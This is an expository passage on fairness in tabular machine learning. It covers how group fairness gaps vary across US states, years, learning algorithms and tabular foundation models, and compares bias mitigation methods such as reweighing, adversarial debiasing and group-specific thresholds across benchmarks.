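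When a model trained in one state was tested in the other 49, both its accuracy and the racial gap could rise or fall. A model adjusted to satisfy statistical parity in its training state often failed to do so in other states.

Asiaee and Aryan's formula accounts for some of this. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 for both groups in every state where a lender uses it. In a state where the groups' base rates are 0.50 and 0.20, the statistical parity difference is −0.18. It is −0.06 where the base rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and −0.30 where they are 0.60 and 0.10. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier better than chance can't satisfy statistical parity under two different sets of base rates unless the changes in the two groups cancel out. Equalized odds carries over exactly from one state to another if people with the same group and label have the same distribution of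 column values in both.

Ding and colleagues repeated the test with equal opportunity, which should have stayed constant between states if the relationship between the columns and income were the same. They found the same unpredictable changes, so that relationship evidently differs too. For example, the same occupation and hours may pay over $50,000 in one state and less in another.

The geographic level at which an auditor or developer works also matters. Ding and colleagues compared one national model with separate models for each state, whose results they then combined. The gap below is the favourable prediction rate for white people minus the rate for black people, in percentage points.

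| Method | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees alone | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| With data transformed before training | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| With adjusted cut-offs | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

State models were about one percentage point more accurate, with or without mitigation, and adjusting their cut-offs still nearly eliminated the national gap.

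Three studies from 2026 have tested how far results carry over between states:

- *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained income models on 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states. Two standard ways of limiting the gap in error rates exceeded the allowed gap in every one of those states.
- *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models of public insurance coverage on 20,000 Californians and tested them in eight states, repeating this 100 times. Three existing fairness methods stayed close to an ordinary classifier in every state, while the paper's own method had the best equal opportunity ratio in all of them.
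- *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) ran the same procedure separately in California and Texas, with income in dollars as the outcome. A fairness constraint left 34.4% of the original disparity in California and 35.7% in Texas, although incomes, group sizes and prediction error all differed.

The failures in 11 states support the warning about moving a model from one state to another. The other two studies suggest that some comparisons, such as which method does best or what share of a disparity remains, vary less between states than the gaps themselves. However, all three studies rely on California, and agreement between two states is weak evidence that a result holds in all fifty.

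### Stability over time

Fairness gaps varied less over time than between states. Ding and colleagues trained income models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the statistical parity and equal opportunity differences stayed almost constant, with or without mitigation. They found much the same on the other Folktables tasks and left open why the gaps varied more between states.

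The short period is one likely reason. National base rates may change little in four years without a recession, while states differ in industries, wages and population.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that the racial gap was less stable in credit-scoring models. It ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 for statistical parity and from 0.01 to 0.08 for equal opportunity, with the largest shifts in 2020 and 2021. But the recession in those test years was simulated, so the result shows how the models respond to an assumed shock. Later years of the American Community Survey would allow a better test, because they record real changes in employment and incomes during the pandemic.

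## What the learning algorithm adds

Two algorithms trained on the same rows can make different mistakes, so part of a measured gap between groups may come from the choice of algorithm. To isolate that part, researchers keep the table, the label and the groups fixed and change only the algorithm.

### How an algorithm can fail a small group

The lender in the earlier example has 900 borrowers in group A and 100 in group B. Borrowers in A repay if they earn over $30,000, and borrowers in B repay if they earn over $20,000.

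Logistic regression computes one weighted sum of the columns, with the same weights for everyone. If the table has a group column or a good proxy, the model can add a fixed amount to group B's scores and get both cut-offs right. But it can't learn that a column matters more in one group than in the other unless someone adds a column combining it with group. Without that added column, the weights mostly suit the larger group when the groups differ in this way.

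A decision tree splits people using a series of yes-or-no questions, so it can split by group first and then use a different income cut-off for each group. But only 25 members of group B earn between the two cut-offs, so a tree that must keep at least 50 people in each final category can't separate them. Boosted trees are more likely to separate them, because each new tree corrects the remaining errors, and those 25 people make up more of the errors once the easier cases are right. However, the later trees may fit chance patterns in the 25 records. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the most common outcome among the most similar past borrowers. About nine in ten borrowers with incomes near $25,000 belong to group A and did not repay, so its prediction for a member of group B with that income will probably be wrong.

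### Tree ensembles and the worst-off subgroup

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, measured such differences by training more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tables. They divided each table into four subgroups using two protected attributes, such as race and sex. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four subgroups.

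The 17 types of model included logistic regression, neural networks, several kinds of tree ensemble, and methods designed to protect the worst-off group or reduce gaps between groups. The tree ensembles were not designed for either purpose, but they matched or beat the specialized methods on every dataset, within statistical uncertainty. The figures below are the highest worst-group accuracy each ordinary model reached. LightGBM is a program for training boosted trees.

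| Table | Rows | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables income | 499,350 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Folktables public coverage | 341,487 | 71.8% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| Diabetes, US health survey | 175,745 | 84.9% | 85.4% | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| Grades, University of Michigan | 169,032 | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Adult | 48,845 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
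| COMPAS | 7,215 | 64.4% | 71.5% | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 75.4% | 78.7% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 72.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 84.2% |

LightGBM beat logistic regression by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points on the five largest tables and by 7.4 to 11.5 points on the three smallest. The larger differences are less reliable because the best of thousands of results on a small test set is partly luck. Gardner and colleagues tried 12,544 settings for LightGBM and eight for logistic regression, and the German Credit test set has only 100 people, or about 25 per subgroup.

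On the large tables, most of the worst-off subgroup's improvement was matched by a rise in overall accuracy. LightGBM's best overall accuracy was 0.6 to 2.3 points higher than logistic regression's. The subgroup's shortfall from overall accuracy therefore shrank by at most 1.5 points, assuming the best figures for overall and subgroup accuracy come from similar settings. Gardner and colleagues did not identify the cause of the trees' advantage, but thought it probably followed from the trees' strong overall performance.

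Worst-group accuracy depended much more on the dataset than on the model. With LightGBM, it ranged from 71.8% on COMPAS to 87.0% on the diabetes survey, a difference of 15.2 points.

Tree ensembles were also less sensitive to their settings than the other models, although this too depended on the table. On Adult, XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.4% with its default settings and 83.6% with the best settings. On German Credit, the best settings raised it from 55.0% to 81.8%. Without tuning, XGBoost was much less accurate for one subgroup there than a tuned logistic regression.

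Worst-group accuracy can't replace the four differences defined at the start, because it counts a wrongly refused loan and a wrongly granted one as equally bad. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy in the worst-off subgroup closely followed overall accuracy, but they found no consistent relationship between accuracy measures and fairness gaps. A model can therefore be more accurate than other models for the worst-off subgroup and still have a wide gap in approval rates.

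### Models that predict from examples

In 2022, boosted trees were the standard choice for tabular data, but tabular foundation models have since overtaken them in many comparisons. These models are neural networks pretrained on a very large number of tables. To use one on a new table, an analyst gives it labelled rows, called the context, together with the rows to predict. The model predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights, a method called in-context learning.

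TabPFN, the best-known model of this kind, learned from millions of synthetic tables whose columns are linked by randomly generated causal rules. TabICL also learned from synthetic tables, and TabDPT from real ones. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), who developed a software library for such models, compared several of them with tree ensembles. On 155 datasets from one benchmark collection, TabPFN-2.5 averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for XGBoost and 82.8% for random forests.

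*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) studies the fairness of TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT on eight datasets: five Folktables tasks for Alabama, a diabetes survey, German Credit, and CelebA, which describes photographs of celebrities with labels such as "attractive". No model consistently did best. TabDPT's fairness gaps were often similar to those of the other two or smaller, although training on real tables might be expected to make it absorb more social bias.

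The gaps differed greatly between datasets. The first column of figures below gives TabPFN's absolute statistical parity difference without mitigation. The other columns give the same measure after three attempts to mitigate bias by changing the data the model sees.

| Table and protected attribute | No mitigation | Groups balanced in the context | Only rows with uncertain group | Correlation remover |
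|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.089 | 0.268 |
| Employment, sex | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Public coverage, sex | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| Travel time, sex | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| Mobility, sex | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| Diabetes, race | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| German Credit, age | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.118 |
| CelebA, sex | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.100 | 0.132 |

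The same model and procedure produced gaps from 0.011 to 0.145. Giving the model equal numbers of examples from each group made little difference, which agrees with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that removing most of a group often changed little. When Kenfack and colleagues increased the context from 100 rows to 5,000, accuracy rose substantially, while the gaps rose slightly and then levelled off at about 700 rows.

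The third approach keeps only rows whose group is hard to guess. The researchers train a separate model to estimate the probability that a person is a woman, then measure on other rows how far its estimates are from the truth. They set a limit that covers 95% of those errors and keep a row only if its estimate is within that limit of both "woman" (1) and "man" (0). If the limit is 0.7, a row with an estimate of 0.6 stays, since it is 0.4 away from "woman" and 0.6 away from "man". The method removes a row with an estimate of 0.9 because it is too far from "man". On the income task, this reduced the gap by over a third and lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 80.1%. On public coverage, it lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and slightly widened the gap.

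The correlation remover's failure depended on the model. The method adjusts each column so that the groups have the same average. If men average 43.3 working hours and women 38.1, and the groups are equally large, it subtracts 2.6 from each man's hours and adds 2.6 to each woman's. A man who works 40 hours then has 37.4, and a woman who works 40 has 42.6. The averages match, but because most people report whole hours, the decimals reveal the person's sex. Logistic regression can't use this pattern. After the adjustment, TabPFN identified the group with 100% accuracy, compared with 77% before it on the income task. When Kenfack and colleagues adjusted only the context and left the rows to predict unchanged, TabPFN's accuracy at identifying the group fell to 54%, and the gap on the income task was smaller than with no mitigation.

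They also compared TabPFN with published results on Adult for Llama 2, a 2023 language model that received each row as text. TabPFN was 85.7% accurate, with a statistical parity difference of 0.170 and an equal opportunity difference of 0.088. Llama 2 was 76.0% accurate, about the same as always guessing the lower income class. Its statistical parity difference was smaller, at 0.140, but its equal opportunity difference was larger, at 0.110.

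### TabPFN against older models

Because TabPFN learned from tables with known causal rules, it might rely less on misleading correlations in real data and therefore be fairer. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested this idea in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* by comparing TabPFN, and a version fine-tuned on each table, with logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network. They used four tables: heart disease, personal banking, law school and Adult.

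These are the results on the heart disease table for one of its two protected attributes:

| Model | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Neural network | 90% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Random forest | 91% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| TabPFN | 96% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 99% | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The most accurate model had the smallest equalized odds difference and the largest statistical parity difference, so whether it was also the fairest depends on the metric. This pattern is expected of a nearly perfect classifier when base rates differ between groups, because it makes few errors in any group and its rates of positive predictions stay close to the base rates.

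The banking table shows a similar split for one attribute. All five models had a statistical parity difference of 0.10 or 0.11, but the equalized odds difference was 0.58 for logistic regression and 0.09 for TabPFN. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model adding a large gap that the data did not require.

The heart disease results need caution because the paper gives the table's size as 303 patients, yet a later experiment uses training sets of 500 rows drawn from it. Liu and colleagues may have used a larger version of the table with repeated records, which would help explain the 99% accuracy.

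#### A misleading column

In one stress test, Liu and colleagues added an artificial column that was higher for people with label 1 in the training data and lower for them in the test data, so a model that relied on it would make many wrong predictions. On the heart disease table, TabPFN's accuracy was 87%, compared with 68% for the random forest and 49% for logistic regression. TabPFN also did best on the banking table. But on the law school data its accuracy fell to 21%, about as low as logistic regression, while the random forest kept 56%. On Adult, all the models scored between 74% and 77%. Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to such correlations, but their results support this for only two of the four tables.

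In this test, logistic regression had the smallest statistical parity difference on the heart disease dataset, at 0.07. But its accuracy was 49%, which means it was failing to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

#### Missing people

In a second test, the researchers removed 70% of the people in certain groups from the training data, such as women with long working hours in Adult and minority students with high admission test scores in the law school data. They compared the result with a random sample of the same size. The figures are averages over two protected attributes.

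| Table and model | Statistical parity difference, random sample | After removal | Equalized odds difference, random sample | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Adult, random forest | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Adult, TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Law school, logistic regression | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Law school, random forest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
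| Law school, TabPFN | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Both gaps widened for every model on Adult, while the equalized odds difference narrowed for every model on the law school data. The direction of the change depended on the table, and the model affected only its size. TabPFN had no general advantage. After the removal, its statistical parity difference was larger than the random forest's on three of the four tables and the same on the heart disease table.

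### Six models on 132 tasks

The studies so far used too few tables to compare the effect of the model with that of the data in any detail. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) used 132 tasks. Of these, 120 came from combining the five Folktables outcomes with three protected attributes (sex, race and age) and eight states. The other 12 came from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, hospital records of diabetes patients, the law school data and CelebA. The table shows average results for models without mitigation, with all gaps as absolute values.

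| Model | Accuracy, 120 tasks | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | Accuracy, 12 tasks | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.096 | 79.6% | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 | 79.3% | 0.097 | 0.106 | 0.092 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 0.113 | 0.147 | 0.100 | 78.6% | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.084 |
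| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.097 | 78.0% | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.107 | 0.134 | 0.094 | 78.4% | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.087 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 0.106 | 0.139 | 0.093 | 73.2% | 0.065 | 0.078 | 0.062 |

The paper describes the two foundation models as the most accurate and the least fair, and the classical models as less accurate but similarly unfair. "Similarly unfair" better describes all the models. On the 120 census tasks, their average statistical parity differences lie within 0.015 of each other, and their equal opportunity differences within 0.007. The foundation models have the largest gaps only on statistical parity, while the random forest has slightly larger gaps on the other two metrics. On the 12 other tasks, a different model has the largest gap on each of the three metrics.

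Statistical parity difference varies much more between tasks than between models. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.12 for each model. It labels this as variation over three random seeds, but changing the seed could hardly move an average over 120 tasks by that much, so it is almost certainly variation between tasks. The standard deviation between the six models' averages is about 0.006, so by this measure the choice of task matters roughly 18 times as much as the choice of model.

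The small differences between models may largely reflect accuracy, because the statistical parity difference grows in proportion to TPR − FPR when both groups have the same error rates. When the two labels are equally common, TPR − FPR equals twice the accuracy minus 1. This gives 0.43 for nearest neighbours and 0.54 for TabICLv2, which is about a quarter higher, but TabICLv2's measured statistical parity difference is only 13% larger. The calculation is rough because the labels in these tasks are not balanced, but it suggests that higher accuracy is enough to explain the foundation models' larger statistical parity difference.

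The classical models also ran with default settings. Tuning might have raised their accuracy and therefore their statistical parity differences. Averages can hide large differences on a single dataset, such as the gap in equalized odds that Liu and colleagues found in the banking data.

### Pretraining a model to be fairer

An analyst who uses a foundation model does not retrain it, so there is no training step in which to add a fairness constraint. FairTFM, the model that Kenfack and colleagues introduced in 2026, includes the constraint in pretraining instead. Each step of pretraining works as follows:

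1. A program generates a synthetic table with 150 rows, six columns and a label with two values.
2. It picks one column at random, takes it out and treats it as the protected attribute. If the column is numerical, the program cuts it into groups of random size. It might put 60% of the rows in the first group, half of the remainder (20%) in the second, and the rest in the third.
3. It splits the rows into a context and a set of queries, and hides the label and the group of every query.
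4. The network turns each query into a list of numbers, called a representation. One small network attached to it predicts the label from the representation, and another predicts the group.
5. Both small networks learn to predict better, but the main network learns to help the first and hinder the second.

The last step relies on gradient reversal. A gradient shows how an error would change with each of a network's weights, and training normally moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. FairTFM reverses the sign of the group gradient before it reaches the main network:

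change in weights = −step size × (gradient of label error − λ × gradient of group error)

The main network therefore learns representations that predict the label but make the group hard to guess, and λ sets how much weight hiding the group gets. Across 300,000 synthetic tables, any column can be protected in one table and ordinary in the next, so the network has to learn to suppress whichever attribute the context marks. A bank could mark sex as the protected column in its labelled examples and would not need to know the sex of new applicants.

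To check that this works, the researchers tried to recover the protected attribute from the representations on the Alabama income task. The AUC was 0.783 with the original columns and 0.542 with FairTFM at λ = 25, where 0.5 is chance. At the milder setting of λ = 0.7, the AUC for predicting the label fell only from 0.834 to 0.805.

The table gives averages over the 120 census tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
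|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.051 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.069 |

Compared with TabPFNv2.5, FairTFM reduced the gaps by 32% to 75%. The paper reports an accuracy loss of 2% to 11%, but the lower figure comes from a comparison with XGBoost. Compared with TabPFNv2.5, accuracy was 5.3% to 10.6% lower, or 4.1 to 8.2 percentage points.

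Part of that accuracy loss comes from FairTFM being a much smaller network than TabPFNv2.5. Kenfack and colleagues also pretrained the same small network without the fairness components. On ten tasks, that version had nearly the same accuracy as FairTFM at λ = 0.7 but larger gaps. Logistic regression and FairTFM at the mild setting were both about 73% accurate on the 120 tasks, but FairTFM's gaps were 27% to 31% smaller, so lower accuracy alone does not explain the reduction.

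FairTFM's strongest setting, λ = 25, is harder to defend. Always guessing the more common label would leave no gap between groups, and it is right about 64% of the time on average over the five national Folktables tasks. If the eight states are similar, TabPFNv2.5 improves on that accuracy by 13 percentage points and FairTFM at this setting by only five.

FairPFN, an earlier foundation model, instead aims for predictions that would not change if a person's protected attribute had been different. Its developers pretrained it on synthetic tables with both a biased and a fair version of the outcome, which also narrowed the gaps between groups. Kenfack and colleagues state that FairTFM offers settings that are both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, but on the census tasks this claim depends on choosing among intermediate versions saved during pretraining. None of the finished versions matches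 FairPFN's statistical parity difference of 0.043 on those tasks. The claim holds more clearly on the 12 other tasks, where FairTFM at λ = 10 has about half FairPFN's statistical parity difference (0.021 against 0.045) and nearly the same accuracy (73.4% against 73.7%).

FairTFM did not always beat classical models with added fairness constraints. When the protected attribute was age, those models had better trade-offs on two of the three metrics. FairTFM's results still depend heavily on the task. At λ = 25, its average statistical parity difference on the census tasks is 0.059, but the reported standard deviation is 0.14, slightly higher than TabPFNv2.5's. If this standard deviation again reflects variation between tasks, some tasks kept gaps far above the 0.1 limit.

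## Whether bias mitigation methods work the same way on every dataset

FairTFM and some other mitigation methods narrow the gap on certain tables but leave it wide on others. Ding and colleagues found that the same method helped in some US states and did almost nothing in others. How well success on one table predicts success on another depends partly on how researchers compare the methods.

### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

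Reweighing is a simple way to change the data. It gives each row a weight that removes the statistical link between group and label:

weight = (share of rows in the group × share of rows with the label) / share of rows with both

Half of the lender's 200 borrowers are in group B, 35% of all borrowers repaid, and 10% are in group B and repaid. Borrowers in group B who repaid therefore get a weight of 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.10 = 1.75. The weight is about 0.81 for group B's defaulters, 0.70 for borrowers in group A who repaid, and 1.30 for group A's defaulters. With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 35%, so the learning algorithm is less likely to give group B low scores.

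Like FairTFM, adversarial debiasing penalizes a model during training when a second model, the adversary, can predict each person's group, but here the adversary works from the first model's predictions. The penalty pushes the first model towards statistical parity if the adversary receives only those predictions, and towards equalized odds if it also receives the true labels.

With group-specific thresholds, the lender keeps the same data, model and scores but uses a different cut-off for each group. If no pair of cut-offs gives equal error rates, the method makes some decisions at random. In the earlier example of the savings record, the true and false positive rates are 0.90 and 0.10 in group A, and 0.70 and 0.30 in group B. Reversing a random quarter of the decisions in group A gives it the same rates as group B. Reversing a random eighth leaves a gap of 0.10 in both rates but reduces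 accuracy by half as much.

### Seven methods on 136 scenarios

Simson and colleagues compared seven methods on every scenario in FairGround:

| Method | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate Impact Remover | Data | Adjusts each column until its values have a similar distribution in both groups |
| Learning Fair Representations | Data | Replaces the columns with a new description of each person that hides the group |
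| Adversarial debiasing | Training | Penalizes predictions that reveal the group |
| Grid search reduction | Training | Trains models with different weights on the fairness constraint and picks one |
| Meta-algorithm | Training | Turns a fairness criterion into constraints on the training problem |
| GerryFair | Training | Limits gaps across many subgroups |
| Group-specific thresholds | Decisions | Adjusts a finished model's decisions by group |

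The last row is uncertain because the paper's main text gives the method as group-specific thresholds, but an appendix table lists calibrated equalized odds. Calibrated equalized odds equalizes one error rate by changing randomly chosen predictions in one group, while trying to keep the scores valid as probabilities.

The baseline was logistic regression without mitigation, and the methods that change the data or the decisions also used logistic regression as their model. Simson and colleagues ran everything with five random seeds, each with its own split into training and test rows. They trained 5,440 models (136 scenarios × 8 procedures × 5 seeds), one for each combination, so they apparently did not search for each method's best settings.

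The raw scores were hard to compare because they differed so much between tables. Both fairness measures ranged from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues therefore subtracted the baseline's score on the same scenario and seed:

change = score with the method − score of plain logistic regression

If a method reduces the statistical parity difference of plain logistic regression from 0.15 to 0.09, the change is −0.06. A negative change is an improvement on the two fairness measures but a loss on the two measures of predictive performance.

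Many of the changes were 0.01 or less in either direction. Simson and colleagues describe these as scenarios where popular methods are ineffective, which is reasonable when the baseline gap is large. But some scenarios, such as sex in the Student Performance dataset, may have had almost no gap to close. Larger improvements in fairness often came with worse predictive performance.

No method ranked first in every scenario. Learning Fair Representations, grid search reduction and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably between scenarios. Adversarial debiasing often improved fairness but greatly reduced performance. Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed because its optimization did not converge or because the labels collapsed into a single class. A classifier that assigns everyone to the same class has no gap between groups, so a reader comparing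 only fairness scores could mistake this failure for success. Other runs exceeded their time limits.

The choice of datasets can reverse a judgement about a method. On the five datasets that FairGround shares with ABCFair, another benchmark, Learning Fair Representations never came first on either fairness measure, while calibrated equalized odds came first at least once on each measure. On the seven datasets that FairGround shares with IBM's toolkit, Learning Fair Representations came first at least once on each measure, while calibrated equalized odds never came first on either. However, coming first once is a weak test of a method.

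### Which properties of a dataset predict success

Simson and colleagues then looked for properties of the tables that might explain these differences. For each method, they trained random forests to predict how well it would do, using each scenario as one training example. The inputs were the properties that FairGround computes, including how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. The forests captured a substantial part of the variation.

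Feature importance measures how much each property contributes to a forest's predictions. For the equalized odds difference, which FairGround computes from true positive rates alone, the predictability of the protected attribute mattered for every method. The difference in base rates was critical for some methods and negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing depended less than the other methods on predictability and more on the proportions of yes-or-no and whole-number columns.

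Predictability plausibly matters because most mitigation methods have little to remove when a dataset lacks strong proxies for the protected attribute. Base rates probably matter most to methods that aim for statistical parity, because these have to move approval rates away from the base rates, which also changes the true positive rates. A method that compares only people with the same label has less need to do this. Simson and colleagues did not test these explanations.

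Feature importance does not show the direction of an effect. If the protected attribute's predictability has high importance, methods could work better on tables full of proxies, worse on them, or best somewhere in between. Importance can also be split arbitrarily between related properties. For example, a forest can often use the protected attribute's highest correlation with any single column in place of its predictability.

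The 136 scenarios are also not independent. The 41 real tables in FairGround come from only 19 sources, and scenarios built from the same table have nearly the same mix of column types. A forest could use that mix to identify the table and base its prediction on the method's other results there. This might explain why column types seemed to matter for adversarial debiasing, although how the columns are coded can also affect how a neural network trains. A stricter test would hold back every scenario from one source, train the forest on the rest, and check whether it could still predict the method's effect. Simson and colleagues call their results "illustrative rather than prescriptive", and an auditor should not use the importance scores to choose a method.

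### Earlier warnings

Researchers had reported unstable results before FairGround, using fewer datasets. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) ran nine experiments, each on a different dataset. They applied three methods to random forests: reweighing, a method that flips predictions to reach equalized odds, and a more general flipping method of their own. They repeated each experiment on 100 train-test splits. In four of the nine experiments, including the one on Adult, no method reached the intended level of fairness. In almost every experiment, the results varied widely between splits, and on many splits the classifier was less fair with mitigation than without it.

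Agrawal and colleagues explained part of the scatter mathematically. The fairness penalty adds a term to the variance of the results for each group, and that term is proportional to

1 / (share of the data that belongs to the group)

This factor is 20 for a group that makes up 5% of the rows and 2 for a group that makes up half. A method that enforces fairness strictly therefore gives the least reliable results when one group is small. In 12 of 27 combinations of experiment and method, a weaker version of the method gave a fairer classifier on new data than the full version. A weaker version of reweighing moves each weight only part of the way from 1 to its full value, so the weight of 1.75 in the lender's data might become 1.375.

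Some of the failures occurred because six of the nine experiments measured how often favourable or unfavourable predictions were correct, which neither reweighing nor the equalized odds method is designed to equalize. The general method targeted the chosen metric but had almost no effect on the Adult dataset.

The choice of metric also mattered in *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), which tested 13 approaches in 18 variants on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit and concluded that "there is no single winner". Every approach improved the metric it targeted but had unpredictable effects on other metrics. Accuracy tended to fall further when the untreated classifier did badly on the target metric. On Adult, for instance, logistic regression was far from statistical parity but had similar error rates for men and women, so methods that aimed for parity generally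 lost more accuracy than those that aimed for equal error rates.

Islam and colleagues also found that methods that adjust finished predictions were on average 2% to 5% less accurate than methods that target the same fairness metric by changing the data or the training. They attributed this to the former acting late, when they no longer have access to all the columns. But the methods adjusting predictions were usually faster, more robust to errors in the training data, and less sensitive to the choice of model.

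### The case for simple thresholds

Cruz and Hardt (2023) disputed the accuracy result in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that earlier comparisons had put thresholds at a disadvantage in two ways. The first was that researchers usually set thresholds to equalize error rates exactly, while the competing methods left some of the gap. As the savings-record example shows, a method that closes only part of the gap will look more accurate even if it is no better.

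The other problem was that the methods being compared often started from different models. A fairness method built on boosted trees may beat thresholds applied to logistic regression because boosted trees give more accurate scores. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt introduced unprocessing, which takes the scores from a fairness-constrained classifier and chooses the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, regardless of the resulting fairness gap between groups.

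Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.20, and a fairness-constrained model is 78% accurate with a gap of 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 79%, the ordinary model probably has the better scores. Adjusting the ordinary model's cut-offs to reach a gap of 0.05 should then give an accuracy of at least 78%.

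Cruz and Hardt combined four standard models with five fairness methods in every way the software allowed, which gave 20 algorithms including the standard models alone. They tested these on the five national Folktables tasks, with four racial groups, and trained each algorithm with 50 random settings, for a total of 1,000 models per task. They then picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and used separate validation rows to adjust its cut-offs to every level of fairness, from its original gap down to zero.

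On all five tasks, this one model matched or beat the other 999 at every level, within statistical uncertainty. The result also held with only the two largest racial groups, and on a medical expenditure survey. The study covered 11,000 models and 11 evaluations. Its results support the conjecture of Ding and colleagues that no method would beat adjusted cut-offs on these tasks. Theory also supports it. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, applying the best cut-offs to those scores gives a classifier close to the best possible one with equal error rates.

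The two problems could also explain much of the accuracy deficit that Islam and colleagues found. They applied the adjustment methods to logistic regression, while the methods that change the training used their own models. The methods also did not all leave the same gap.

Fairness methods were still useful in Cruz and Hardt's experiment. In three of the five tasks, a fairness method was applied to the winning model during training or data preparation. These models won because their scores were more accurate, and adjusting the cut-offs then set the level of fairness. Training takes much longer with some fairness methods, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may have improved the scores.

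Tuning can also shrink the differences between more elaborate methods. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) compared methods that act during training and found that tuning their settings could bring them to similar results. Because fairness scores vary so much, it warns against ranking methods by a single run and suggests choosing between them on other criteria.

These findings are compatible with FairGround's unstable rankings. Simson and colleagues compared methods much as a practitioner using default settings would, usually on top of logistic regression, and may not have tested plain thresholds at all. Cruz and Hardt compared the best result each approach reached after extensive tuning. But they measured fairness only as equal error rates, and five of their six datasets come from one US survey. They left out COMPAS and German Credit because of known problems with both. Their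 result is strong evidence about large tables with accurate models, but weaker evidence about the many small tables in FairGround, where scores are less accurate and each cut-off depends on few people.

With group-specific thresholds, the lender must also know each applicant's group and apply a different rule to each group, which the law may not allow.

### Where thresholds fail

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) evaluated Fairlearn's thresholding tool eight times, using datasets on courts, income, law school (used twice), health, school grades and two kinds of lending. The thresholds reduced the model's statistical parity difference in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05.

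Mitigation had failed in five of the cases with large gaps, but all five became improvements after either leaving out very small groups or choosing the cut-offs on rows that the model had not trained on. The second change matters because a flexible model's scores look more accurate on its training rows than on new people. Cruz and Hardt had avoided the error of choosing cut-offs on training rows by using validation rows.

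The results for small gaps are less informative because there are only four cases, and a gap already close to zero has much more room to grow than to shrink. It is still reasonable to check for a gap before trying to repair one, as Narla recommends.

Thresholds can also be sensitive to small changes in the data. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applied them to logistic regression on several closely related versions of a heart disease dataset. The fairness gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.25, while calibrated equalized odds stayed stable on the same data.

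Results were more favourable when Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained classifiers on artificial records made with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. Methods that adjust predictions gave the most stable balance of fairness and performance as the amount of noise varied. Reweighing also reduced gaps reliably but often lost more performance. One of the four datasets was COMPAS, with about 5,000 people, so the advantage was not limited to very large tables.

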